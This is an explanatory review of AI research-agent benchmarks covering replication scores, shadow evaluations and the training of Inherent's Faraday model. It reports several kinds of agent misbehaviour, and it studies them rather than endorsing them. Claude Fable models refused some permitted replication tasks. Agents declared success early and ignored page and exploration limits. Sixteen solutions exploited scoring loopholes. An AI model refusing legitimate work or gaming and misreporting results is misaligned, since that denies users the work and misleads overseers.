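The rubrics contain 3,168 criteria, and the score is a weighted average, as in PaperBench. Wu and colleagues sort the criteria into modelling (is this the right experiment?), execution (did it run properly?) and validation (do the results support the claim?). They count a paper as fully replicated if the agent scores above 90%.

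| Model | Average score | Papers fully replicated, of 93 | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11 | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.1% | 9 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
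| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5 | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.5% | 7 | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

For 71 of the papers, no agent managed a full replication. All 80 successes came from the other 22, half of which were each fully replicated by only one or two agents.

The order at the top of the table means little. The results contain one outcome per model and paper, and GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by a single paper. The two GPT models ran in Codex and all the others in Claude Code, which may not suit the models that Anthropic didn't make. Fable 5.1 refused 11 tasks and Fable 5 refused 13. Claude Opus 5 did those tasks instead, and its scores counted as theirs. GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models tested, also graded the criteria that need expert interpretation.

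Every model scored lowest on validation, which also seems to count for most of the overall score. GPT-6 Astra's overall score lies about two-thirds of the way from its modelling and execution scores down to its validation score, and most other models are similar. If validation carries two-thirds of the marks, an agent with full marks for modelling and execution still needs over 85% in validation to count as successful. In 304 of the 930 outcomes, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of these were full replications.

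One of the failures involved an eight-element smartphone antenna system. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both simulated it and matched some secondary measurements, but neither matched the central claim about how much of the signal the antennas reflect instead of transmitting. GPT-6 Astra had written down a critical length but never used it in the antenna's geometry. Opus 5 ran its simulations on a very fine grid until the answer was stable. This showed that it had solved its own model accurately, but the model didn't behave like the antenna in the paper.

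Another task involved a component that passes light from a fibre into a chip and should work equally well for both polarisations of the light. GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution and 41.9% for validation. At one of the lengths it tested, almost none of the light in one polarisation got through, which should have been a warning. Kimi K3 built the best model of the device, but part of its simulation returned no valid numbers.

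Agents in PaperBenchX could compare their output with the published numbers, unlike those in AutoExperiment. Some may not have made the comparison, while others may have seen the mismatch but not found its cause. The scores don't separate these two cases, which would need different fixes.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The same agent can look fairly good on a test that reports average scores and nearly useless on one that counts finished papers. The median PaperBenchX task has 38 criteria. If they all counted equally and were pass or fail, an agent could miss at most three and still score above 90%. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each criterion would average 80%, but it would score above 90% on only about 4% of such tasks.

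GPT-6 Astra met 59% of the criteria and fully replicated 13 papers. If the criteria were independent, an agent with that average would almost never fully replicate a paper, but they aren't. Astra evidently did very well on some papers and badly on many others. This is more useful to someone using the agent than the same average spread evenly across papers, provided they can tell which papers it got right.

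The harness matters partly because it determines what happens when an agent thinks it has finished. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) addresses the same early stopping that hurt o1 and o3-mini. An agent whose instructions only ask it to complete the replication may announce success before the evidence exists. The paper's remedy is to have the agent record its progress on each result in a set of files and pass checks before it can mark the result as matched. IterativeAgent forces a model to keep working until time runs out, whereas these checks show it what is still missing. Early stopping persists in newer models, as Wu and colleagues also found runs that ended too soon and left nothing to score.

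Time limits are hard to compare across benchmarks. Raising o1's limit from 12 to 36 hours increased its PaperBench score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. In PaperBenchX, agents worked for 3.3 to 6.8 hours on average, but in a sample of 200 runs from four models, the scientific software itself took up more than half of the measured time. An agent may therefore get only a few chances to correct a mistake. Replica's one-hour limit leaves much less time for corrections.

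Taking more turns within the limit didn't reliably improve scores either. Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and GPT-6 Astra averaged 349, but their scores were almost the same. On the smartphone antenna, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that early decisions matter more, since an agent that sets up the wrong experiment can spend hours refining it. The antenna failures fit that explanation, but the team hasn't tested it, for example by giving agents a correct set-up to start from.

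Computing power also varies. Starace and colleagues let later users of PaperBench choose their own time limits and hardware and only ask them to report both, so two scores can come from very different amounts of time and computing power even when both runs follow the rules.

OpenAI's own series of PaperBench results shows that models have improved, but the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21% and GPT-6 Astra's 59% about a year and a half later is not a reliable measure of that progress. The two figures come from different papers, rubrics, judges and harnesses, and nobody knows what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score on PaperBenchX.

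The choice of papers may affect scores more than the choice of model. In PaperBenchX, the ten models averaged 84% in materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. That 50-point gap is larger than the 32-point gap between the best and worst models, though the exact figures are uncertain because the two fields have only four and five tasks, respectively. Of the 93 tasks, 70 involve antennas, other radio-frequency devices or photonics. With more materials science tasks and fewer antenna tasks, the same agents would have scored much higher.

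## Does success at replication show research skill?

Success at replication shows that an agent can carry out research that someone else has planned, but not that it could have planned the research itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed experiments almost as efficiently as human experts when it had a fixed score to improve. But when it took on the open questions behind two unpublished papers, the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts.

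### What replication covers

Testers can't observe research skill directly, so they infer it from an agent's results on particular tasks. Construct validity, the match between a test and the ability it is meant to measure, can fail in two ways. The tasks may leave out part of the ability, as a driving test in an empty car park leaves out traffic. Or the score may depend on something else, as a spelling score depends on eyesight when the words are on the classroom wall.

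*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research into implementation (writing code, debugging it and running experiments) and "research taste" (picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results). Replication tests implementation thoroughly and taste partly. An agent with one hour to replicate an experiment that originally took a week must decide whether to use a smaller network, less data or fewer training steps, and a bad choice can remove the effect the paper reports. The agent must also decide whether a noisy curve supports the paper's claim.

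Replication doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question, because the paper's authors already chose it, probably after dropping others. The agent also knows roughly what result to expect. Even if the testers black out a figure or delete the numbers, the agent can still infer from the text that the method works. So if its experiment shows no effect, the agent has good reason to suspect its own code. A researcher who gets the same null result when testing a new idea may not know whether the code is broken, the experiment is too small or the idea is wrong.

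Replication also hardly tests whether an agent knows when to drop an idea, because giving up is nearly always a mistake in a benchmark of sound papers.

### The case for replication as a measure

Supervisors often start research students on replicating a published method, in large part because papers leave out details that the students must work out. Suppose a paper doesn't give the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a network. The student has to do a small piece of research to find one, forming a hypothesis about the value from similar papers, testing it on a small network, and revising it based on how the training went.

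A test can also predict an ability without measuring every part of it. If the agents that replicate papers best also do the best original research, replication scores are a useful and fairly cheap indicator, even though replication doesn't require an agent to choose a research question. Tests of open-ended research have so far covered too few agents and papers to check whether the same agents do best at both.

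The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students replicate papers as part of their training, but universities still require a thesis for a doctorate. A supervisor can also assume that a student who is good at experiments has some sense of which ones are worth doing, because people usually develop the two abilities together, but agents may not. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, surveyed their own co-authors before showing them any results. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, but failed at the research.

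### Open questions, graded by people who had worked on them

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, does its own study and writes it up. The paper's authors then review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

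They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about how to describe and control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was about a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it received before. Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a harness called OpenClaw. The model had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of credit for calls to Anthropic's models, a separate allowance of GPU time and full internet access.

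The authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). The literature reviews impressed them, as did the hundreds of GPU hours of experiments that the agents ran without trouble. They also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failures that came after that stage. The last column below covers whether an ordinary replication task would have exposed each one.

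| Failure | What happened | Would replication expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings | Mostly not, since the paper sets the standard |
| Uncreative response to criticism | They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments | Partly, but the agent can fall back on the paper's design |
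| No return from dead ends | The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the days that remained | Rarely, since the paper supplies an approach that works |
| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent | Yes |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers broke the page limit, and the agents ignored rules on how long to explore | Yes, if the run is long enough |

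The detector agent's case shows how knowing the answer in advance can help an agent. After several signals from inside the model failed to reveal the change in the data, the agent argued that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". An agent replicating a paper that reported a working detector would have had a reason to keep looking.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. One reviewer was built on the same model as the agents, and it never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed serious problems with minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

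One objection is that the harness was at fault. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*'s publisher, includes an expert's view that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would fix some of the problems. That is probably right for budgets and page limits, which software can enforce. It is less clear how a harness would help an agent choose better data. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

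Other limits are harder to answer. The evaluation used only two questions. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the papers. The task required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report couldn't say so and stop. The core team also notes that several of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. These limits could have shifted the scores somewhat, but the findings that agents broke page limits and left budgets unspent don't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

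Opus 4.8 is also no longer Anthropic's best model, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow. But agents also did poorly in a later test with a different design. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, had recent agents look for a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the technique's gain. The test used only one technique, which may have been unusually hard to match.

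### Matching or beating the published result

Some benchmarks give the agent the paper's problem and measure of success but hide the method. The agent then has to find its own way to match or beat the paper's result. This task is more open-ended than replication and, unlike a shadow evaluation, can be scored by a program.

*NatureBench* (2026) has 90 such tasks from papers in Nature-family journals, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design. The agent gets the data and a description of the task, with the paper's identity and method removed. It has four hours and usually one GPU. The score is the relative gap between the agent's result and the published one:

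g = (agent's result − published result) / published result

The sign of g is reversed for measures such as error, where lower is better. If the paper reports an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent gets 0.84, g is 0.05. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve agents tested, matched or beat the published result (g of at least 0) on 47.8% of the tasks and clearly beat it (g above 0.1) on 17.8%. The 17.8% figure understates what agents can do on some tasks, because accuracy can't exceed 1. If a paper already reports 0.91 or more, even a perfect answer gives a g below 0.1.

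To check that the tasks were sound, the designers also gave two models the source papers and told them to follow the published methods. With the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result or beat it on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the paper, it fully matched or beat the result on 33 (36.7%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 21 successes with the paper and 24 without. So having the method and being told to use it didn't help, even though the threshold for success was slightly lower with the paper. Some original methods may need more than four hours and one GPU, and an agent that is free to choose its method can pick one that needs less time or compute. Whatever the cause, following a method and solving the problem it was made for seem to be partly separate skills.

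When agents were free to choose, their choices weren't very inventive. In 45.5% of the valid successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard machine-learning prediction task. The most common cause of failure, at 45.1%, was choosing the wrong method. Agents could also submit repeatedly during a run and see each time how far they were from the published result, which is a great help that a scientist with a new question doesn't have.

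In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), based largely at the University of California, Berkeley, set a similar challenge in computer science. They took code released with research papers, deleted the part that made up each paper's contribution and had agents write a replacement. (One of the 48 tasks is instead an original code-breaking challenge, and a few tasks share a source.) The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions for a score on practice cases, but only its final choice counts, and that version must meet every threshold on every case in a hidden final set to pass.

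The thresholds come from running the original code. No agent passed one task, which involves a method that speeds up AI video generation by calculating some parts exactly and estimating the rest. The agent's version must take at most 96% of the original's time and keep the picture quality within narrow limits. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and more accurate on average, but it failed because the quality of two clips was too low.

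Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, and all 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. Each agent tried each task once, so the 58% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a later version of the leaderboard, two Gemini 4 models have 26 passes each and Opus 5.5 has 28, a difference well within that margin.

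These results are impressive, since the code to beat came from specialists. But the designers had already decided which component to improve and how to measure the improvement. The scores also didn't reflect what may have been the best idea in the study. In a task to make a system for private database lookups more efficient, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a trick that disk arrays use to recover lost data. No other passing agent reduced the size of the lookups nearly as much, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the code.

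Ideas like this seem to be rare. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by agents to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts. Most combined known techniques. Sixteen exploited a loophole in the scoring, and at most three took a truly new approach.

### Experimental judgement without the coding

An agent may fail at research because it has bad ideas or because it can't implement good ones. TasteVal separates the two. The model being tested acts as the researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. A second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. TasteVal has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each run has 40 hours of computing time on one high-end GPU.

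Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, but didn't allow them AI help with the thinking. They took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and measured how much less computing time a model needed. If the expert takes 40 GPU hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

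Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human attempts. Yet the authors rejected the same model's papers in the shadow evaluations. The harness and subjects differed, but so did the kind of problem. In TasteVal, the agent has a clear goal and gets a reliable score after each experiment, whereas in the shadow evaluations it had to work out for itself what would count as progress.

A smaller experiment in TasteVal suggests the same thing. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data used to check progress, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts also never tried this harder version, so they might have slowed down as well.

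The models also had a weakness in interpreting results. In the strongest human attempts, people began by repeating a run to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This matters for replication too, because a small mismatch with a published number means little until the agent knows how much its own results vary.

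Jaffe and Sherburn looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was absent from the literature. This is weak evidence that the models lack originality, because the human submissions had no such component either, and 92% of them used or combined existing techniques without changing them. Forty GPU hours of work on a set problem may neither require a new idea nor be enough to produce one.

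Neither TasteVal nor the benchmarks based on papers test an agent's choice of problem. *rTaste* (2026) comes a little closer. An agent proposes five cheap experiments and ranks them before anyone knows the outcomes, and a separate program then tries to run all five. The experiment that the auditors valued most was the agent's first choice more often than chance would predict. Anthropic has built a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, called TASTE, to test whether models prefer the same ones as experienced researchers. But researchers often disagree about proposals. Although Anthropic selected pairs to increase agreement, it estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Replication avoids this problem because graders can compare an agent's results with the published ones.

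### When the agent has seen the answer

Contamination is the other way construct validity can fail, because an agent can score well by remembering. Most crudely, it can copy a result from memory. More subtly, it can remember how to fill the gaps in a paper, which are supposed to require judgement. If the paper leaves out the learning rate and the agent picks the value the authors used, it may have reasoned its way there or seen their code in training, and the work looks the same either way. Contamination therefore inflates scores on the part of replication that most resembles research.

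NatureBench and FrontierCS 2 both turn off web access, but this only stops an agent from finding answers during the run. Even with titles and authors' names removed, a model could recognise a paper from its dataset.

It is also hard to find out what a model remembers. In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 post about predicting the content of papers, readers discussed a check that relied partly on whether models could name a paper's authors. In one apparent success, a model gave the surname Wang, which is common enough to guess. The post's authors agreed that their check "was not great". Such checks can also miss real contamination, because a model may have learned a method without remembering who wrote about it.

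Using new material is safer. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, and Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and haven't released them. Mang and colleagues are keeping more than 100 further tasks private. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for errors, and unpublished papers soon become public, as one of the two in the shadow evaluations already has. *An AI Scientist benchmark*, from the British government research agency ARIA, describes a more radical solution, in which an agent does experiments in simulated worlds with different laws of nature, where real scientific knowledge is no use. This rules out recall, but the worlds are simple, and success in them may not carry over to real laboratories.

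Requiring agents to beat the published result also makes memory less useful. An agent that recited the authors' deleted code perfectly would get full marks in an ordinary replication test, but it would fail the video task, because its version would take 100% of the original's time and the limit is 96%. Memory could still give the agent a good starting point, or supply an improvement that somebody published later.

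### When the paper is wrong

If the published result is false, a careful agent will fail to match it. A grader that rewards only matches will then score that agent lower than one that adjusted its experiment until its results matched the paper's.

For a test of ability, the simplest remedy is to check published results before using them as targets. FrontierCS 2 does this by measuring the authors' code, so an exaggerated claim in a paper can't raise the target. NatureBench takes its targets from the papers. Its designers dropped 45 defective tasks after the trial runs with the source papers. On the 16 remaining tasks that both models reproduced, the median result was 0.26% worse than the published one. That is reassuring about those 16, though less so than it seems, because runs more than 5% worse didn't count as reproductions, and it is little evidence about the other 74.

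Doubtful papers can't be removed from the test when the aim is to find them, so how strongly a failed replication counts against a paper depends on how good the agent is. Suppose 10 out of 100 papers report false results, and an agent matches 60% of the true results and none of the false ones. It will fail on the 10 false results and on 36 of the 90 true ones, so only 10 of its 46 failures, or 22%, will be on false results. If it could match 95% of the true results, it would fail on only four or five of them, and about 69% of its failures would be on false results. An agent therefore needs a good record on results known to hold before anyone should treat its failures as evidence against a paper.

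The agent also needs to get credit for reporting that a result doesn't hold, provided it has evidence. At a minimum, it should repeat the experiment with different random seeds, show that the experiment was large enough to detect the effect, and run the same code on a case where the answer is known. Otherwise graders will reward the mistake that the detector agent made when it tried a few things that didn't work and claimed that nothing could. An agent that reasoned this way in a replication would reject a sound paper.

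## How was Faraday trained, and what did it score?

Inherent trained Faraday by having an existing 27-billion-parameter model attempt 242 tasks repeatedly and reinforcing its behavior in the attempts that a model judge scored highest. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of 68 held-out tasks, with an average lead of 6% over Opus 4.8 and 8% over GPT-5.5.

Inherent, a London company whose founders came from DeepMind, Microsoft and Reka AI, launched in 2026 with $50 million from investors, according to The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so it must consider its effect on society as well as its shareholders' returns.

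### From a paper to a task

Falck and colleagues chose 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images as well as text, to turn them into tasks. Gemini first finds every results plot in the main text, along with its caption. It then draws a box around a plot and redraws it if a check finds a poor fit. The software permanently deletes everything inside the box from the PDF. The agent gets the caption and the edited paper, and the judge gets the deleted figure.

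The team looked at every task and dropped those in which part of the figure was still visible, the plot didn't show results, or the caption was wrong. Some errors seem to have got through, since the team corrected the captions of 17% of the tasks shortly before training ended. A paper yields between 1 and 13 tasks, with a median of 2, so a paper with many plots affects the average score far more than a paper with one.

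Making tasks this way takes little human time. Falck and colleagues estimate that the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, whereas each PaperBench rubric took weeks of work with one of the paper's authors. PaperBench's 20 papers may be enough for a test but are probably too few for training.

All 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers. The 68 held-out tasks come from "AI for science" papers, in which researchers apply machine learning to problems such as forecasting the weather or finding new crystals. A good score on them is evidence that skill at replicating papers carries over to another field. But Replica has no held-out machine-learning tasks, so if Faraday does worse on the held-out set, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the new papers and how much from the new field.

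The agent gets an hour, an internet connection, one-seventh of an H200 graphics chip, and paid access to commercial language models, because some of the papers' experiments use them. It may not look up the original paper, use code derived from it, or work out the missing data from other parts of the text. It may compare its finished figure with the rest of the paper and try to improve the figure. If the original experiment fits into the hour, the agent must run it at full size and loses marks for shrinking it unnecessarily. The agent must hand in a figure and a write-up, and save successive versions of its work so that the judge can see how the figure was made.

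### How a run earns its reward

Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the deleted figure. One rubric is for a statistics paper from 2000 about boosting, a method that adds up many simple decision rules. The deleted figure shows how each of ten input variables affects the prediction. For full marks on visual fidelity, the agent must produce ten panels, one per variable. Panels for only two or five variables earn 0.5, and a plot of error rates earns 0.

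The same rubric gives 0.5 for implementation if the agent uses rules that combine several variables, because the effect of each variable is then no longer separate. Using fewer rounds of boosting or less data doesn't lower the score as long as the curves keep their shape. The agent never sees the rubric, which makes it harder to tailor its work to the grading criteria.

The judge is GPT-5.5, running in Codex. It has ten minutes in the agent's own workspace, with the deleted figure, the record of the run and the same computing power, so it can rerun the code. The run's score is the plain average of its scores on the five dimensions:

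score = (visual fidelity + claim reproduction + implementation fidelity + experimental effort + integrity) / 5

The three sample rubrics in the paper cover only the first four dimensions. The instructions for integrity are presumably the same for every task.

The marks for implementation, effort and integrity depend mainly on how the agent worked. A run with full marks for these three and none for the figure or the claim would still score 0.6. A Replica score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent replicated 60% of a result, and it isn't comparable with the 59% that GPT-6 Astra scored on PaperBenchX. In one of the sample rubrics, a run can also get full marks for claim reproduction if it reproduces most of the expected pattern and clearly reports which part failed. This gives agents less reason to force their results to match the paper's.

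### Training on the scores

Falck and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They left those weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of added weights, a common way to save memory. In its harness, the model plans the experiments and interprets the results, but hands the coding to another agent. That agent was GPT-5.5 in the later stages of training and in the final tests.

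At each training step, the model attempts ten tasks, with eight runs per task. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares runs on the same task with one another. In Inherent's version, the advantage of run i is its score minus the average score of the other seven:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven scores) / 7

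Training makes what the model wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The judge scores each run in a group three times, and the three scores are averaged before the comparison. In an invented example, run A's scores are 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84, which average 0.80.

| Run | Score | Average of the other seven | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.46 | +0.34 |
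| B | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.49 | +0.06 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| G | 0.38 | 0.52 | −0.14 |
| H | 0.20 | 0.54 | −0.34 |

Training pushes the model towards run A and away from run H, and the model learns nothing from D and E. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which this example omits.) The advantages of C and F are so small that slightly higher or lower scores from the judge could reverse them, and training would then reinforce the worse run. Averaging three independent scores cuts the random error by a factor of about 1.7 (√3).

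A single score for the whole run also says little about which parts of it were good. Late in training, Faraday's runs had about 50 turns on average, where a turn is one message from the model along with any commands it contains. A run can succeed because of one good decision in turn 5 and in spite of a pointless detour in turn 30. The judge therefore gives each turn a weight, u. The software rescales the weights so that

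Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes) in turn k. This moves credit between turns without changing the total.

Suppose run A had only three turns: a plan of 1,000 tokens, an instruction to the coding agent of 1,000 and a write-up of 2,000. Weights of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4 satisfy the rule, because 2,000 + 1,200 + 800 = 4,000. Each token in the plan gets an advantage of 2.0 × 0.34 = 0.68, and each token in the write-up gets 0.4 × 0.34, or about 0.14. In practice, the judge gave most credit to the early and middle parts of runs, and more to turns that handed work to the coding agent.

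Falck and colleagues tested this step by continuing to train a late version of the model with equal credit for every turn. The average score collapsed after about 50 training steps, whereas it kept rising when credit varied by turn. This is a single comparison, and most of Faraday's training had used equal credit, so varying credit by turn may matter only in the later stages.

The team changed the recipe several times along the way:

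| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | 30-minute runs, with GPT-5.4 mini as the coding agent, one judge score per run and equal credit for every turn |
| 101–382 | A doubled learning rate, and more precise arithmetic when generating runs |
| 383–489 | 60-minute runs, with GPT-5.5 as the coding agent |
| 491–635 | Three judge scores per run, and credit by turn |
| 636–659 | Corrected captions |

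So only about the last quarter of training averaged three scores and shared credit by turn. At 80 runs per step, training took about 53,000 runs in total, or more than 200 per training task.

### The main results

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, both at extra-high thinking effort. All the agents had the same materials, time limit, hardware and judge, and made eight runs per task. Faraday's average score over the eight runs was higher than both rivals' on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks (about 41 of 68).

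Three equally good agents would each lead on about a third of the tasks, so Faraday's 60% is a clear win. As an estimate of how Faraday would do on similar tasks, the 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and probably more because some of the tasks share a paper. The 73% is weaker evidence because Faraday had practised each of those tasks more than 200 times.

The size of the average lead is less clear, because "a 6% improvement over Claude" could mean six percentage points or a relative gain of 6%. If Opus 4.8 had averaged 0.50, for example, Faraday would have averaged 0.56 on the first reading and 0.53 on the second. The share of tasks won doesn't show which reading is right, because it leaves out the margins. The relative reading is safer to assume, since scores can't exceed 1 and it therefore always gives the smaller lead.

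Even six points would be a modest gain, because an agent could achieve it by raising its score by 0.3 on just one of the five dimensions.

The effect of training on Qwen itself was larger, moving it from last place to first among the agents tested. The untrained model ran in the same harness, with GPT-5.5 as its coding agent. The other agents included GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Falck and colleagues ran in Claude Code.

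Faraday also had the highest average in every research area, although the margins varied. Papers on language models were the hardest for the agents, and those on classical machine learning and statistics were the easiest. All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains less about these papers, and that newer experiments often need more computing power, so they are harder to scale down sensibly. If the first explanation is right, scores on older papers partly reflect recall of the training data.

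In their announcement, Falck and colleagues say that Faraday struggles less with recent research, and they present this as scientific skill applied to work the original Qwen model had never seen. But the trend by year comes from the papers Faraday was trained on. Even if Qwen had never seen the recent ones, Faraday had practised on them, which could also explain why its scores fell less.

The breakdown by rubric dimension also covers only the training tasks. Faraday beat the other agents on experimental effort, claim reproduction and visual fidelity. It roughly matched Opus 4.8 on implementation fidelity and integrity. This complicates the claim that Faraday is a more rigorous scientist, because following the paper's method and not cheating are a large part of rigour. Its advantage over Opus 4.8 came mostly from running more thorough experiments and producing figures that better supported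 the paper's claim.

Some of the difference in effort may come from stopping too early, which also hurt several models on PaperBench. In another experiment, Opus 4.8 reviewed GPT-5.5's runs on the training tasks and wrote it new instructions. In them, Opus 4.8 criticized agents for handing in their work with more than 40 minutes unused and told GPT-5.5 to keep going. The new instructions barely raised GPT-5.5's score, so if early stopping was the problem, telling the agent to continue wasn't enough to fix it.

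### Full-scale experiments

Faraday had trained only on experiments of up to an hour on a fraction of one chip. To test it on larger ones, Falck and colleagues chose one figure from each of eight papers outside the training set, five in AI for science and three in machine learning. Opus 4.8 estimated the time and hardware each experiment needed at its original size, up to eight hours on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Three of the papers came out too late to be in the original training data of any model involved.

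Faraday scored higher than Opus 4.8 on average and on five of the eight tasks, with only one run per agent on each task. If the agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five tasks 36% of the time, so the count of wins is very weak evidence that Faraday is better at this scale. The results do suggest that Faraday's skills didn't decline sharply when the experiments became longer. Falck and colleagues add that they haven't checked the judge against human ratings on experiments of this size, and that a stronger claim would need more tasks.

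### Invented results

Another test used invented target figures for experiments that nobody had done. Falck and colleagues randomly picked five papers from the training set and five from the held-out set, and had Opus 4.8 write two variants of one figure from each. The first variant keeps the claim but changes the data, while the second keeps the setting but changes the claim, usually to its opposite. Opus 4.8 rewrote the caption, the figure and the text of the paper to match.

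One of the papers introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The original figure shows that training can become unstable without a correction step. In the first variant, the figure shows the same thing with pictures of clothing instead of handwritten digits. In the second, training goes just as well without the correction.

Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants, with eight runs per task. Memorising the published figures would help little on these variants, so the result is some evidence against memorisation as the explanation. Falck and colleagues suggest that Faraday also innovates better "in a weak sense", but caution that they never validated the judge on invented tasks. Like ordinary replication, the test doesn't cover choosing what to study. It also leaves out Opus 4.8, the stronger of the two main rivals.

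The reversed claims are a bigger problem, because many are probably false. If Adam's correction step matters, for example, a properly run experiment will contradict the rewritten paper. A high score could then mean that Faraday ran such an experiment and reported the mismatch, or that it found settings in which the false claim appeared to hold. The scores alone don't show which of these the judge rewarded. The variants that keep the original claim are easier to interpret, but there are only ten.

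### What "more rigorous" meant in practice

To find out what Faraday did differently, Falck and colleagues read the runs where it beat the best Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempts by the largest margins. Two of their examples come from the training tasks.

The first is the figure with the rectangular pulses. The paper is about LSTMs, neural networks with memory cells and "gates" that control what enters and leaves them. It adds "peephole" connections, which let the gates read the memory cells directly. The network didn't learn the task at first in either Faraday's run or GPT-5.5's.

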